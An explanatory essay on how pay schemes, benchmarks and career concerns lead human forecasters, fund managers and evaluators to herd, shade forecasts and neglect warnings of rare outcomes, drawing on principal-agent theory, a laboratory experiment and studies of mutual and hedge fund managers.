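# How pay and career risk lead forecasters and evaluators to neglect rare outcomes

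## What forecasters and evaluators are paid for

A forecaster, fund manager, credit analyst, auditor or safety tester sells judgement to somebody who cannot easily check it. Economists describe this as a relation between a principal, who needs a forecast, judgement or decision, and an agent, who supplies it but has their own interests. The theory of how principals should pay agents developed mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, around examples such as employees, lawyers, doctors and chief executives. It is especially relevant to people whose work includes tail outcomes, meaning unlikely outcomes with large consequences, such as a market crash, a default by a highly rated borrower, or a dangerous failure in a product that passed its tests. In most years none of these happens, so an agent who ignored the possibility ends the year with the same record as one who studied it.

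In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) recalls meeting the problem in his first job. The Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom sent him, a 23-year-old mathematician, to its factories to collect data for a planning model that would help top management decide where to invest. The factory staff wanted to know which numbers would get their own plans funded. The data came slowly, and he became less and less sure he could trust them. Headquarters controlled the money, and how it planned to use the staff's information affected what they gave him.

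### Effort, luck and careers

In the simplest model the agent chooses a level of effort *e*, and the principal sees only a result *x = e + ε*, where *ε* stands for luck and measurement error. For a forecaster, effort would include checking the data and working through the scenario that nobody wants to think about. The principal cannot see any of this and so pays on *x*, say a salary plus a share *α* of the result. But agents dislike risk, and pay that moves with *x* exposes them to luck. In the version that Holmström presents, the best share is

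*α = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)*

where *r* is the agent's aversion to risk, *σ²* the variance of the luck, and *c″* the rate at which extra effort becomes more costly. The noisier the measure, the weaker the incentive should be.

Besides bonuses, an analyst hopes for promotion, more clients or a better job elsewhere. Economists call these motives career concerns. Career risk is the chance that an agent will lose a job, promotion, clients or reputation because of a choice, regardless of how the choice affects the principal.

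In Holmström's model of career concerns, restated in Yildirim (2024), *Collective vs. Relative Performance Evaluation with Career Concerns*, agents work to raise their future salaries, even without a bonus. Output is the sum of talent, effort and luck, and nobody knows the agent's talent, including the agent. Employers observe output, subtract the effort they expect, and revise their estimate of talent by a fraction of the remaining surprise. The fraction is *σ²(talent) / (σ²(talent) + σ²(luck))*, so they revise more when they know little about the agent's talent and when luck plays a small part. They base the next salary offer on the new estimate, so agents work hard to look talented. Employers expect this effort, but agents keep it up because they would look untalented if they stopped. Effort is strongest early in a career and fades as the agent's record lengthens. *Corrigendum to “Managerial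 Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some errors in the original mathematics and leaves the results qualitatively the same.

The economist Eugene Fama argued, roughly, that reputation could take the place of a contract. Holmström could derive this only under narrow assumptions, and he found that career concerns create a new problem when the agent chooses which risks to take. In an invented example, employers give a manager an even chance of being talented. A project succeeds 80% of the time under a talented manager and 40% of the time under any other, so 60% of the time overall. Success would raise the employers' estimate of talent from 50% to 67%, and failure would lower it to 25%. Weighted by their chances, these average 50%, so the project adds risk to the manager's reputation without improving it on average. A manager who dislikes risk will report that no worthwhile project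 came along, and the firm cannot prove otherwise. A forecaster with an unusual warning that events could plainly refute is in much the same position.

### Jobs with several parts

Most jobs combine tasks that an employer can measure with tasks it cannot. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled a worker who divides attention among them. When time spent on one task leaves less for the others, a bonus for the measured task leads the worker to spend less time on the rest. They discussed the American debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills in the test.

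Their strongest result concerns a contractor who remodels a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without some attention to detail, the best linear contract is a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. Any such bonus would lead the contractor to focus entirely on finishing on time. The result assumes that people do some work willingly. A contractor on a flat fee works until the work stops being agreeable, and divides the time as the owner asks.

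This applies fairly directly to forecasting. A central forecast of growth or inflation is scored every quarter, while a study of what could go badly wrong may be scored once in a career, if ever. Any reward for the quarterly score leads even honest forecasters to spend less time on such studies.

Holmström sees the same pattern in the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, though he grants that explanations of the spill vary widely. BP encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive. Successful exploration was easy to measure, while a slight delay in repairing a backup system may have seemed to carry minimal risk. His other example is Wells Fargo, where some branch managers opened accounts without their customers' knowledge as sales targets tightened. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but the penalties came to $185 million, and he thinks the damage to the bank's reputation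 cost far more.

Holmström and Milgrom propose splitting the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest under weak ones. By that logic, an organisation that cares about tail outcomes should assign the work on them to someone whose pay does not depend on the quarterly numbers. This solves only part of the problem, because a person on flat pay still has a career, and Holmström points out that career concerns pull effort towards visible tasks in much the same way as bonuses do.

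### The case for benchmarks

A benchmark is the index, peer group or consensus against which a principal compares an agent's results. There is a good argument for benchmarks, even though they are easy to blame for timid forecasts and crowded trades. MIT Sloan retells the Nobel committee's example of a manager whose pay depends only on her firm's share price. She gains when the whole economy does well and loses when it does badly, neither of which is her doing. Comparing her firm with similar firms removes much of that luck.

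Judging a fund manager against similar funds can remove most of the luck from the measured return. Suppose movements of the whole market give a fund's yearly return a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the manager's own luck adds an independent 5. The variance due to luck in the raw return is 225 + 25 = 250. Subtracting the average return of a large group of similar funds cancels the market's part and leaves about 25. If *rc″* is 0.01 in the formula above, the best bonus share rises from 0.29 to 0.80. The manager then bears less risk from luck and has more incentive to work.

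Holmstrom (1981), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, argues that comparing agents is useful only because it gives information about what each one did. In his words, "Competition per se is worthless." The value of a benchmark therefore depends on what the agents share. Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024), in *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, a review of five decades of this theory, cite traders who depend on one stock index as a standard case for comparison. When one agent's good luck tends to mean another's bad luck, collective rewards usually work better. Holmstrom adds that comparing colleagues can harm cooperation, and that filtering the oil price entirely out of oil executives' pay would distort their investment decisions, since responding to the oil price is part of their job.

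Subtracting the peer group's average return from a fund's own creates a problem for tail outcomes, because it removes the effects of shared neglect along with those of shared luck. If every fund in the group holds securities that would collapse in the same crash, the crash lowers each return and the group average together, so the relative scores barely change, even though each fund manager might have seen the danger and stayed out. Yildirim has a parallel result about talent. If a manager hires two people of identical but unknown ability and promises to tell future employers only the difference between their results, ability cancels out of the difference, so neither person has any career reason to make an effort.

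Rajan (2005), in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, applied the point to finance three years before the 2008 crisis, when he was research director of the International Monetary Fund. He accepted that comparison with peers can improve performance, but he expected two bad effects. Managers would take tail risks that investors could not see, because such risks pay well most of the time and make the manager look skilled. Managers would also herd, because a manager who holds what everybody else holds cannot fall far behind. Herding means moving one's choice or report toward those of others against one's own information. In a boom the two habits reinforce each other, because managers who bear a small chance of sudden collapse are reassured that their peers bear it too.

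### Four pay rules

How much of this applies to a given agent depends on what the principal rewards. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) distinguishes forecasters who want a good reputation, those who compete to be the most accurate, and those with a bias. A slightly different division, into four pay rules, suits a wider range of agents.

Employers and clients usually judge fund managers by how closely their returns follow an index. The tracking error is the standard deviation of the gap between the two. Protection against a crash costs a little each year without one, which lowers the fund's return relative to the index.

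Other agents depend on a reputation for accuracy, and clients and employers judge their skill by comparing their forecasts with outcomes. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani, 2006) shows that if the audience takes forecasts at face value, forecasters who want to seem well informed shift their forecasts toward the prior mean, which is what people expected before there was any new information.

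Contests that rank forecasters have the opposite effect. When only the winner gets a prize, a forecast that resembles everyone else's does a contestant little good, and Ottaviani finds that contestants spread their forecasts out too far. Some may then predict a disaster because it sets them apart.

Lastly, some forecasters and evaluators are rewarded for keeping the goodwill of a paying client. A company that sells bonds chooses and pays the agency that rates them, and a factory may choose and pay the auditor who measures its emissions. Such a client can take its business elsewhere after an unwelcome finding, even a correct one, and accuracy may do little to make up for the lost contract.

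Real jobs combine these rules. Rajan describes investment managers who are compared with their peers twice, once in their pay formula and again when investors move money to the funds with the best recent returns.

### Three kinds of neglect

"Ignoring" a tail outcome can mean several things, and which one is meant affects both what evidence exists and what would fix the problem. An agent may never investigate the outcome, as the multitask model predicts. This is hard to detect afterwards because there is no suppressed memo to find, and the agent may sincerely have no view.

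An agent may also know of the danger and not report it, either for fear of displeasing a client or out of career concerns, as with the manager who claims to have found no project worth proposing. A duty to disclose can remedy this silence, but it does nothing about agents who never looked. It may also lead more agents not to look, since anyone who must report every bad finding has a reason to find fewer.

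People also report dangers without changing their decisions, which is less familiar but fairly common. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, Keynes compared professional investment to Old Maid and musical chairs. People enjoy these games even though they all know that the bad card is going round, or that there will be too few chairs when the music stops. More information would not change what the players do, because each expects to pass the card on in time.

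### A three-year review

An event with a 2% chance of happening each year, independently of other years, has a 94% chance (0.98³) of not happening in three years. If a principal reviews two forecasters every three years, and only one of them has studied the event and allowed for it, then in 94% of reviews the principal cannot tell from the results which one did. If studying the event takes time or money that would otherwise have improved the measured results, the forecaster who ignored it will have better results in those reviews.

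With the same numbers, neglect benefits the agent in 94% of reviews and is exposed in 6%. An agent who simply weighs expected gains against expected losses will therefore choose care only if the penalty for being caught is at least about 16 times the gain from neglect. Waiting for a longer record does not help much, because it takes 35 years for the event to become more likely than not. A principal does better with an agent who covers many separate risks, since with fifty independent events of this kind, 95% of three-year reviews would contain at least one. But the most important risks often share a cause, in which case fifty of them may be little more informative than one.

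In theory, a severe enough penalty can motivate an agent even if it is rarely imposed. James Mirrlees showed that when luck follows a normal distribution, a principal can get as close as desired to the ideal outcome by punishing only extremely bad results, and punishing those extremely severely. Holmström explains that a result that extreme is overwhelming evidence that the agent slacked. He also calls the example extremely unrealistic. It requires unlimited punishments, but a forecaster can lose a job only once and may have moved on before the event happens. Also, a market crash, unlike a very bad sales figure, is not by itself evidence that the forecaster was idle. The principal has to examine what the forecaster said and did beforehand, and will probably judge it against what everyone else was saying at the time.

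That last habit protects the agent who neglected the danger along with everyone else, and it exposes the one who broke ranks. Keynes thought that people who fail in the usual way keep a better reputation than people who succeed in an unusual one. He had in mind the long-term investor who must answer to committees, boards or banks. If the investor succeeds, that only confirms their belief that he is rash. If he fails in the short run, which is very likely, they show him little mercy.

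## A laboratory test of forecasters who want to look well informed

Keynes described an investor for whom it is safer to fail with others than to succeed alone. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) formalised this idea in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showing that managers who worry about their standing in the labour market may copy each other's investments and ignore substantial private information. This is bad for society but can be rational for the manager. Later theorists reduced the argument to one forecaster facing one evaluator, a setup simple enough to test on people in a laboratory.

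### Sharing the blame

In the 1990 model, two managers, A and B, decide in turn whether to invest. The investment makes money if the state is high and loses money if it is low, and *α* is the probability of the high state before anyone has private information. Each manager is smart with probability *θ* and otherwise dumb, and nobody, including the managers, knows which. Each privately receives a good or a bad signal. A smart manager gets a good signal with probability *p* in the high state and a lower probability *q* in the low state. A dumb manager gets a good signal with probability *z* in either state, so that signal is noise. B sees A's choice before choosing. Then everybody learns the state, and the labour market revises its opinion of both managers, who care only about that opinion.

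Scharfstein and Stein also assumed that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes, because they look at the same evidence and investment outcomes are partly unpredictable. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, describes a simple version in which two smart managers always receive the same signal. Suppose half of all managers are smart, an investment is equally likely to pay or not, and a smart manager's signal is right 80% of the time. Manager A has declined to invest, which suggests a bad signal, and manager B has a good signal. The two signals cancel, so B still thinks the investment is as likely to pay as not.

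If B invests even though A declined, the market will put the chance that B is smart at 53% if the investment pays off and 13% if it fails, or 33% on average. If B also declines, and the market takes that as B's honest view, the chance is 65% if declining proves right and 46% if it proves wrong, or about 56% on average, so B declines. A wrong decision lowers B's reputation by four points if A was wrong too, but by 37 if B was wrong alone. Once the market realises that B would copy A in any case, copying leaves B's reputation at the original 50%, which is still much better than the 33% average from investing.

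Scharfstein and Stein thought that this sort of herding required smart managers' errors to be correlated. Ten years later, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that it does not, in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*. The original model also assumed that smart and dumb managers receive good signals equally often overall. When signals are symmetric (*q = 1 − p* and *z = 1/2*), that holds only if *α* is exactly 1/2. At that value, with independent errors, B is indifferent between copying A and following the signal. If *α* is even slightly above 1/2, B copies A's decision to invest even though errors are independent and there is no blame to share. A's good signal and B's bad one cancel, which returns B's estimate to *α*, so investing is more likely to look right.

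The same reasoning gives a condition for a forecaster with nobody to copy. Let *p(θ) = θp + (1 − θ)z*, the chance that a forecaster of unknown ability gets a good signal in the high state. With symmetric signals this is simply how often such a forecaster's signal is right. An honest report of either signal can survive only if

*1 − p(θ) ≤ α ≤ p(θ)*

In the numerical example *p(θ)* is 0.65, so *α* has to lie between 35% and 65%. Outside that range, the unlikely state remains the less likely one even after a signal for it, so a forecaster who wants to be right will report whatever people already expected.

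Forecasters with good private reasons to believe they are able are less likely to withhold their own views, because they can gain by standing out. Ottaviani and Sørensen calculate how confident such a manager must be in their own ability to contradict a predecessor. With the numbers used above, the manager must believe they are at least 55% likely to be smart if errors are independent, and at least 67% if smart managers make the same errors. Sharing blame therefore gives managers another reason to herd, which matters most for those who know something about their own ability.

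### Why the forecaster shades

*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) gives a more general model of a single forecaster. Cheap talk is economists' term for messages that cost nothing to send. An expert privately receives a signal about the state of the world and sends a message to an evaluator. The evaluator later sees the actual state, compares it with the message, and judges how good the expert's information is. The expert cares only about making that judgment as favourable as possible.

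Experts can have a reason to misreport their signals even though the evaluator checks each report against the outcome. Suppose the evaluator believes whatever the expert reports. Able experts get signals close to the truth, so a report far from the outcome makes the expert look less able. An expert with an extreme signal knows that some of it is probably noise and that the outcome will probably be nearer to what everyone expected, so it is safer to report a milder signal.

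Suppose everyone expects growth of 2%, while a forecaster's private evidence, taken alone, points to −2%. If the evidence is as reliable as the general expectation, the sensible forecast is 0%, halfway between them. With normally distributed uncertainty, the forecaster does best by pretending that the private evidence itself pointed to 0%. A trusting evaluator averages that with 2% and ends up with a forecast of 1%, so the forecaster has in effect discounted the evidence twice.

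An experienced evaluator would allow for this, but then the forecaster has a reason to shade the forecast differently. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that, apart from special cases, no equilibrium exists in which the forecaster reveals the signal exactly. In the normal example, however, there is always a much coarser equilibrium, in which the forecaster reveals only whether the signal was above or below the expected value. A forecaster whose evidence points below 2% expects growth below 2% and is willing to be judged on that prediction. But evidence of 1.9% growth then produces the same report as evidence of a 5% collapse.

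Forecasters gain nothing on average by shading their forecasts towards the prior expectation, because an evaluator who understands the game is not fooled. They are honest if there is no prior expectation to shade towards, and a principal who can verify the message could in theory induce honesty with a suitable payment. Forecasters who know how good they are still shade if the evaluator expects to hear the raw signal, though the better ones shade less. They exaggerate if the evaluator expects to hear their considered forecast.

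These ideas are hard to test on working forecasters because researchers rarely know what private evidence the forecasters had, and other motives can produce the same behaviour. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, describe information cascades, in which people investing for themselves copy others because earlier choices reveal something about what the others know. In their simplest example, once those who have invested outnumber those who have declined by two, every later investor rationally ignores their own signal and invests. If each signal is right 55% of the time, the crowd settles on the wrong choice about 43% of the time, even though career concerns play no part. A record of trades looks much the same whether investors copy others to learn from them or to protect their careers. Bikhchandani and Sharma conclude that even after a researcher removes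 the effect of public news, the remaining clustering could come from cascades, reputation or pay, and that telling these apart would require data on what investors privately expected.

### Balls inside balls

Experimenters can supply that missing information in a laboratory because they create the private evidence themselves. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) ran such an experiment at Bocconi University in Milan for *Looking into Crystal Balls*. The main sessions had 94 participants, half reporters and half evaluators, who kept their roles throughout.

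Each round used a virtual ball with a coloured core inside an opaque coloured shell. The core was the state of the world and the shell was the reporter's signal. The computer tossed a coin to choose between two urns of ten balls. Every shell matched its core in the informative urn, but only half did in the uninformative urn, so there the shell gave no clue to the core. Neither player knew which urn the ball had come from. The informative urn corresponds to a well-informed forecaster, and the other to one who is guessing.

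Both players knew how many of the ten balls had blue cores, which was six in some rounds and eight in others. When six did, the informative urn held six balls that were blue throughout and four that were orange throughout. The uninformative urn also had six blue cores and four orange ones, but three of the blue cores had orange shells and two of the orange cores had blue shells.

The reporter had to tell the evaluator the colour of the shell. Before seeing it, the reporter chose either to report the true colour or to report blue regardless. The only possible lie was therefore to call an orange shell blue, which hid a signal of the less likely state. This makes the game a reasonable model of suppressing a warning.

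The evaluator then saw the report and the core, and stated the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. Reporters earned that probability in euros, so an assessment of 60% paid 60 cents. Under their own pay rule, evaluators did best by stating what they believed. Each session had 64 rounds, with a new random partner in each round, and the prior changed every 16 rounds. Reporters earned about €36 on average and evaluators about €40, including €5 for turning up.

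If the evaluator trusts the report, a reporter who sees an orange shell wants to name whichever colour the core is more likely to be. A match between report and core raises the evaluator's assessment from 1/2 to 2/3, because matches always happen with the informative urn and half the time with the other. A mismatch cuts it to zero, because the informative urn never produces one.

Let *r* be the prior probability of an orange core. Over the two urns together, a shell matches its core three times in four. An orange shell goes with an orange core with probability 0.75*r*, and with a blue core with probability 0.25(1 − *r*). After an orange shell, the probability that the core is orange is therefore

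*0.75r / (0.75r + 0.25(1 − r)) = 1.5r / (r + 0.5)*

This comes to 67% with four orange cores in ten and 43% with two in ten. It reaches 50% when *r* is 25%. That agrees with the condition from 2000, under which a signal that is right three times in four allows honesty for priors between 25% and 75%. So honesty can be an equilibrium in the rounds with four orange cores but not in those with two.

Even with six, honest reporting is not guaranteed. If evaluators suspect that reporters always claim blue, a blue report is uninformative and leaves the assessment at 50%. An honest orange report then has an expected assessment of only 44%, because it is right two times in three and the assessment is 2/3 when it is right and zero when it is wrong. Honestly reporting orange gives a higher expected assessment than claiming blue only if evaluators think that more than four in seven reporters are being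 honest.

### Who hid the orange shells

Meloso and colleagues based their main results on the second block of rounds at each prior, when subjects had some experience. Reporters chose the plan of hiding orange shells in 51% of rounds with six blue cores and in 63% of rounds with eight. Hiding was common even where honesty could have been an equilibrium. As predicted, it increased when the state was more certain in advance.

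Reporters differed widely. About 41% hid orange most of the time under both priors. Another 15% followed the theory's recommended strategy, mostly honest with six blue cores and mostly not with eight. And 30% were mostly honest under both, although with eight blue cores an honest plan cost them about 10 cents each time they saw an orange shell. The researchers think a dislike of lying may explain this group. With practice, the share of honest plans fell from 44% in the first block to 37% in the second when there were eight blue cores, but did not clearly change when there were six.

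With eight blue cores, reporters hid orange more often, so a blue report followed by an orange core should have counted less against the reporter, who might well have seen orange and concealed it. An evaluator who knew how reporters really behaved would have given such a report 44%, but the actual evaluators gave 30% on average. They seem to have treated accuracy as a sign of honesty and error as a sign of lying, which the theory had not predicted. This made hiding less attractive, but reporters still gained from it with eight blue cores.

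Perhaps reporters hid orange shells when there were six blue cores because they could not tell what the evaluators believed. To test this, the researchers recruited new subjects to report to computerised evaluators, which applied Bayes' rule correctly but differed in their assumptions about reporters. One type treated every report as honest. Another started with no view about how many reporters were honest and learned from experience. A third started the same way but did not learn. The table gives the share of rounds in which experienced reporters chose to hide orange shells. The rates with computerised evaluators are calculated from the regression estimates in Meloso and colleagues, and differences of a few points are well within the noise.

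| Evaluator | Six blue cores in ten | Eight blue cores in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 51% | 63% |
| Computer that takes every report as honest | 34% | 66% |
| Computer that learns from experience | 53% | 63% |
| Computer with a fixed open mind | 55% | 65% |

Complete trust made a clear difference with six blue cores, where two thirds of plans became honest. It made no difference with eight, because hiding was the better choice whatever the evaluator believed. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to get warnings about unlikely events simply by trusting the forecaster. Meloso and colleagues advise firms to rely on experts more when the answer is very uncertain and to discount their advice when the answer already seems fairly clear.

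### A one per cent event

The experiment had no true tail outcomes, since even the rarer colour had a prior of one in five, but the formula extends to rarer events. If orange stands for a financial crisis with a prior of 1%, a signal that a crisis is coming raises its probability to 0.015/0.51, or about 3%. A forecaster who raises the alarm after that signal will be wrong about 97 times in 100. With a trusting evaluator, the alarm has an expected assessment of 2%, against 65% for silence. The comparable figures with eight blue cores are 29% and 38%, so the gain from keeping quiet is more than six times as large in the crisis case.

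The warning would still have been useful. If the crisis would cost €1 billion, the signal raises the expected loss from €10 million to about €29 million, which makes it worth spending €20 million on a precaution that reliably prevents the crisis. A forecaster paid only for reputation suppresses the signal, so the principal does not buy the precaution. A calm forecast also gives the principal no reassurance, because the forecaster would have issued it with or without the signal.

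More accurate forecasters would help, but by the condition above, an honest warning of a 1% event requires a signal that is right at least 99% of the time. If smart forecasters are never wrong and dumb ones are right half the time, the evaluator would have to be at least 98% sure beforehand that the forecaster was smart.

All this is an extrapolation. The reporters could only say orange or blue, whereas a real forecaster can write that the chance of a crisis has risen from 1% to 3%. Forecasters who write this do not risk their reputation on the crisis happening, but they probably do not improve it much either, because a single quiet year is about equally likely under both figures.

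The subjects were also volunteers in a university laboratory, presumably mostly students, playing for less than a euro a round. More importantly, hiding an orange shell did little harm. It hurt only the evaluator, who had less information and could expect to earn somewhat less from the assessment. Reporters earned nothing by preventing that loss, which was trivial compared with the damage that a suppressed warning of a crisis can allow. Professionals who care about the consequences, or who have their own savings at stake, may report more honestly. The 30% of reporters who were mostly honest anyway give some support to this, although an event with a 1% chance would test their honesty much more.

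### Getting experts to admit ignorance

A forecaster who has looked into a rare danger and found no clear answer has a related problem, because admitting this may make them look poorly informed. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) opens with a story about the basketball executive Daryl Morey. When interviewers at the consultancy McKinsey told him he was not certain enough in his opinions, he replied that this was because he wasn't certain.

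In the model, an expert is either competent or incompetent, and knows which. The question is either answerable or unanswerable. A competent expert learns the answer if there is one, and otherwise learns that there isn't. An incompetent expert learns nothing. The expert then gives an answer or admits to not having one, and the decision-maker acts and later judges the expert's competence.

Backus and Little show that experts who care only about their reputation never admit ignorance if the decision-maker later learns only whether their answer was right. Competent experts facing an unanswerable question are in the same position as incompetent experts, because neither know the answer and both face the same rewards. A wrong guess therefore reveals only that the expert didn't know, which an admission would also have revealed, while a right guess makes the expert look better. Experts still never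 admit ignorance if they also care a little about the quality of the decision.

The result assumes that the decision-maker cannot treat every wrong guess as proof of incompetence. If she could, the threat might sometimes keep experts honest. Backus and Little make this assumption because she has no reason to think that incompetent experts guess more than competent ones who know just as little.

The outcome changes if the evaluator also learns afterwards whether the question was answerable. A competent expert who says "I don't know" to an unanswerable question can expect the evaluator to learn that it was unanswerable, while any guess would be exposed as a bluff. An incompetent expert does not know whether the question is answerable. Suppose half of all experts are competent, 30% of questions are answerable, and the likelier answer is right 99% of the time. An incompetent expert who admits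 ignorance keeps a reputation of 50% if the question proves unanswerable and falls to zero otherwise, for an average of 35%. Guessing the likelier answer earns a reputation of 100% if the question was answerable and the guess is right, and zero otherwise, for an average of about 30%. Incompetent experts therefore also do better by admitting ignorance. If 60% of questions were answerable, admitting ignorance would average 20% and guessing about 59%. Incompetent experts would then no longer reliably admit ignorance, though competent ones still could.

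For rare events, this kind of check is more practical than waiting to see what happens, since a crisis may take decades to arrive. Backus and Little suggest that other experts could judge whether a question was answerable without trying to answer it themselves. For the same reason, they recommend that experts should often have other experts as their managers. Their argument is purely theoretical, and it concerns admitting ignorance, which is easier than announcing a 3% chance of disaster. The check also depends on reviewers who are free of the same worries, because someone with a reputation in the field may be reluctant to call a question unanswerable when colleagues answer it every quarter.

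## Fund managers judged against an index

The reporters in Milan could hide only the colour of a ball. A fund manager who privately fears a crash has to buy or sell something, and the employer can then measure how far the portfolio departs from the index. The usual measure is tracking error, the standard deviation of the gap in returns:

*TE = √Var(R_P − R_B)*

Here *R_P* is the portfolio's return and *R_B* is the benchmark's. Analysts estimate tracking error from past returns or forecast it from current holdings. Tracking error measures how much the gap between the two returns varies, so a fund that has fallen exactly 1.5 percentage points short of its index every year has a past tracking error of zero.

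### Minimising tracking error

In 1992 the economist Richard Roll worked out which portfolio a manager would choose in order to beat an index by a given amount on average with as little tracking error as possible. As *Another Look at Portfolio Optimization under Tracking-Error Constraints* recounts, he noticed that such portfolios have several undesirable properties. To see why, treat the portfolio as the index plus a set of bets, in which the manager holds more of some shares than the index does and less of others. If *A* is the return on the bets, then *R_P = R_B + A*, and the variance of the whole portfolio is

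*Var(R_P) = Var(R_B) + 2Cov(R_B, A) + Var(A)*

The investor's risk depends on all three terms, but tracking error depends only on the last. A manager who minimises tracking error has no reason to look for bets that offset the risks of the index. Without other constraints, the manager's best bets are the same whatever the index contains.

Economists call a portfolio efficient if no other portfolio with the same expected return has a lower variance. If the index is efficient, the manager's portfolio will be too. If the index is inefficient, its variance is above the minimum for its expected return, and the variance of the manager's portfolio is above the minimum for its own, higher expected return by the same amount.

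Suppose an index has an expected return of 7% and a standard deviation of 18%, while a better mix of the same shares would have the same expected return and a standard deviation of 14%. The index's surplus variance is 18² − 14² = 128. Suppose also that the safest mix has an expected return of 4%, and that the manager aims for 8%, where the lowest possible standard deviation is 16%. If the manager minimises tracking error, the portfolio keeps the index's surplus variance, so its variance is 16² + 128 = 384 and its standard deviation is 19.6%. Its tracking error is 2.9%. The efficient portfolio would give investors the same expected return with a standard deviation of 16%, but its tracking error is 11.7%, so a manager whose employer watches tracking error will avoid it.

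Roll suggested also limiting the portfolio's beta, its sensitivity to movements in the benchmark. Jorion (2003), in *Portfolio Optimization with Tracking-Error Constraints*, studied managers who must keep tracking error at a set level and found that they too hold seriously inefficient portfolios if they ignore total risk. On a graph of expected return against variance, the portfolios with a given tracking error form an ellipse. Because the ellipse is flat, a manager near the top can give up a little expected return for a large reduction in total risk. Jorion therefore recommends limiting total volatility as well as tracking error.

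### How fund companies pay their managers

Investors pay a fund company, which pays the managers who choose the shares. Ma, Tang and Wang (2024), in *Managerial Incentives in the Mutual Fund Industry*, a survey of the research, report that 93% of the American funds in one early sample paid the company purely a percentage of assets. A company may charge a performance fee, but since 1971 American law has required the fee to fall as much when the fund trails its benchmark as it rises when the fund beats it by the same amount. The law does not cover managers' pay, in which performance bonuses predominate. Companies measure performance for these bonuses over periods of three months to ten years, with an average of three years.

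About 80% of American mutual funds explicitly base managers' pay on performance relative to a benchmark, according to a figure cited in *Is There Too Much Benchmarking in Asset Management?* (Kashyap, Kovrijnykh and colleagues, 2021). The benchmark can be an index, a group of similar funds, or both. Evans, Gómez and colleagues (2024), in *Peer Versus Pure Benchmarks in the Compensation of Mutual Fund Managers*, read the pay disclosures of 1,043 American stock funds from 2006 to 2012. About 29% compared the manager only with an index such as the S&P 500, 21% only with similar funds, and 50% with both.

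A manager can remove any risk of falling behind an index by copying it exactly. Copying rivals is harder because a manager can't see what they know or what they are about to buy. Evans and colleagues found that managers compared only with an index behaved more like closet indexers, who charge for active management but hold something close to the index. Managers compared with their peers departed further from the index, and their funds' returns, measured before fees against the benchmarks in their prospectuses, were 0.78 percentage points a year higher. The contracts may not have caused all of these differences, since the companies that chose peer benchmarks also tended to have more sophisticated investors.

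These disclosures give the type of benchmark but not how much pay depends on it. A study that matched 531 fund managers in Sweden to their tax records found only a weak link between pay and performance. A one-standard-deviation increase in return relative to the benchmark raised pay by about 3%, while a comparable increase in the fee revenue from the manager's funds had nearly ten times the effect. American census data suggest a stronger link. Ma and colleagues report that an extra 1% in average abnormal return over three years raised a manager's pay by 5.3%, mainly because investors move their money to funds that have done well.

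### What happens to managers who fall behind

Managers can lose their jobs even where bonuses are small. Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, studied 453 people who ran American growth or growth-and-income funds between 1992 and 1994. They counted a manager as terminated if he or she left a fund and then either disappeared from the industry's main database or managed less money than before. This happened in 15.5% of 1,320 yearly observations. Some of these managers may have left by choice, but those who disappeared had on average performed worse than any other group of leavers.

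A manager of the average age, 44, whose risk-adjusted return was ten percentage points worse than average was about 7 percentage points more likely to be fired. For a manager ten years younger, the increase was 14 points. This fits Holmström's model of career concerns, though Chevalier and Ellison note that older managers may simply have become entrenched.

For managers under 45, trailing the market raised the chance of termination much more than beating it lowered that chance. Each percentage point below the market raised the chance by about 1.7 points, while each point above lowered it by only about 0.3. A bet with equal chances of finishing five points ahead or behind would therefore raise a young manager's chance of termination by about 3.5 points on average, even though investors would lose nothing on average. This gave young managers a reason to avoid the bet that older managers did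 not have.

Chevalier and Ellison also asked whether employers punish unusual portfolios regardless of their returns. They measured how much each fund's allocation across ten industries differed from that of similar funds. For a 35-year-old manager, a difference one standard deviation larger than average added 4.5 percentage points to the chance of termination if the fund trailed the market. If the fund beat the market, the estimated increase was 2.0 points, which could easily be due to chance. For a 45-year-old, the figures were 2.7 and 0.4 points. They found no sign that young managers gained job security when their unusual portfolios beat the market.

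They cite Jeff Vinik, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund, as an example of how fund managers used to be criticised. The press criticised him for concentrating on technology shares in 1995, when he beat 80% of growth funds, and again for moving into cash and bonds in 1996. He trailed the market by six points that year and left, despite an outstanding overall record.

Younger managers seem to have adapted. A manager ten years younger than average held a mix of industries about 11% closer to the norm, and also stayed closer to the usual levels of risk. Other differences between younger and older managers may explain this, and the data are now three decades old, but later research broadly agrees. In *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2011) found in a large sample that managers take less risk relative to their peers when their jobs are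 less secure. However, managers far behind or far ahead of their peers tend to take more risk. Those far behind may do so because they expect to lose their jobs anyway.

Hedge fund managers also suffer for falling behind. Ellul, Pagano and Scognamiglio (2017), in *Career Risk and Market Discipline in Asset Management*, traced the careers of 1,948 people who had worked for hedge fund companies, 661 of whom had been through a fund liquidation. They matched 587 of these with people of similar education, experience and rank whose funds had stayed open, and compared the two groups' careers for five years before and after the liquidations. Beforehand, both groups had been advancing at about the same rate.

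Liquidation mainly hurt senior managers whose funds had, on average, lagged their benchmarks over the previous two years. They fell about half a level further on a six-level job scale than senior managers whose funds closed after normal performance. Their estimated annual pay also fell by $752,000 more, a difference equal to about a quarter of their previous pay. Liquidation after normal performance did no clear harm to senior managers' rank or pay, and mid-level staff suffered little in either case.

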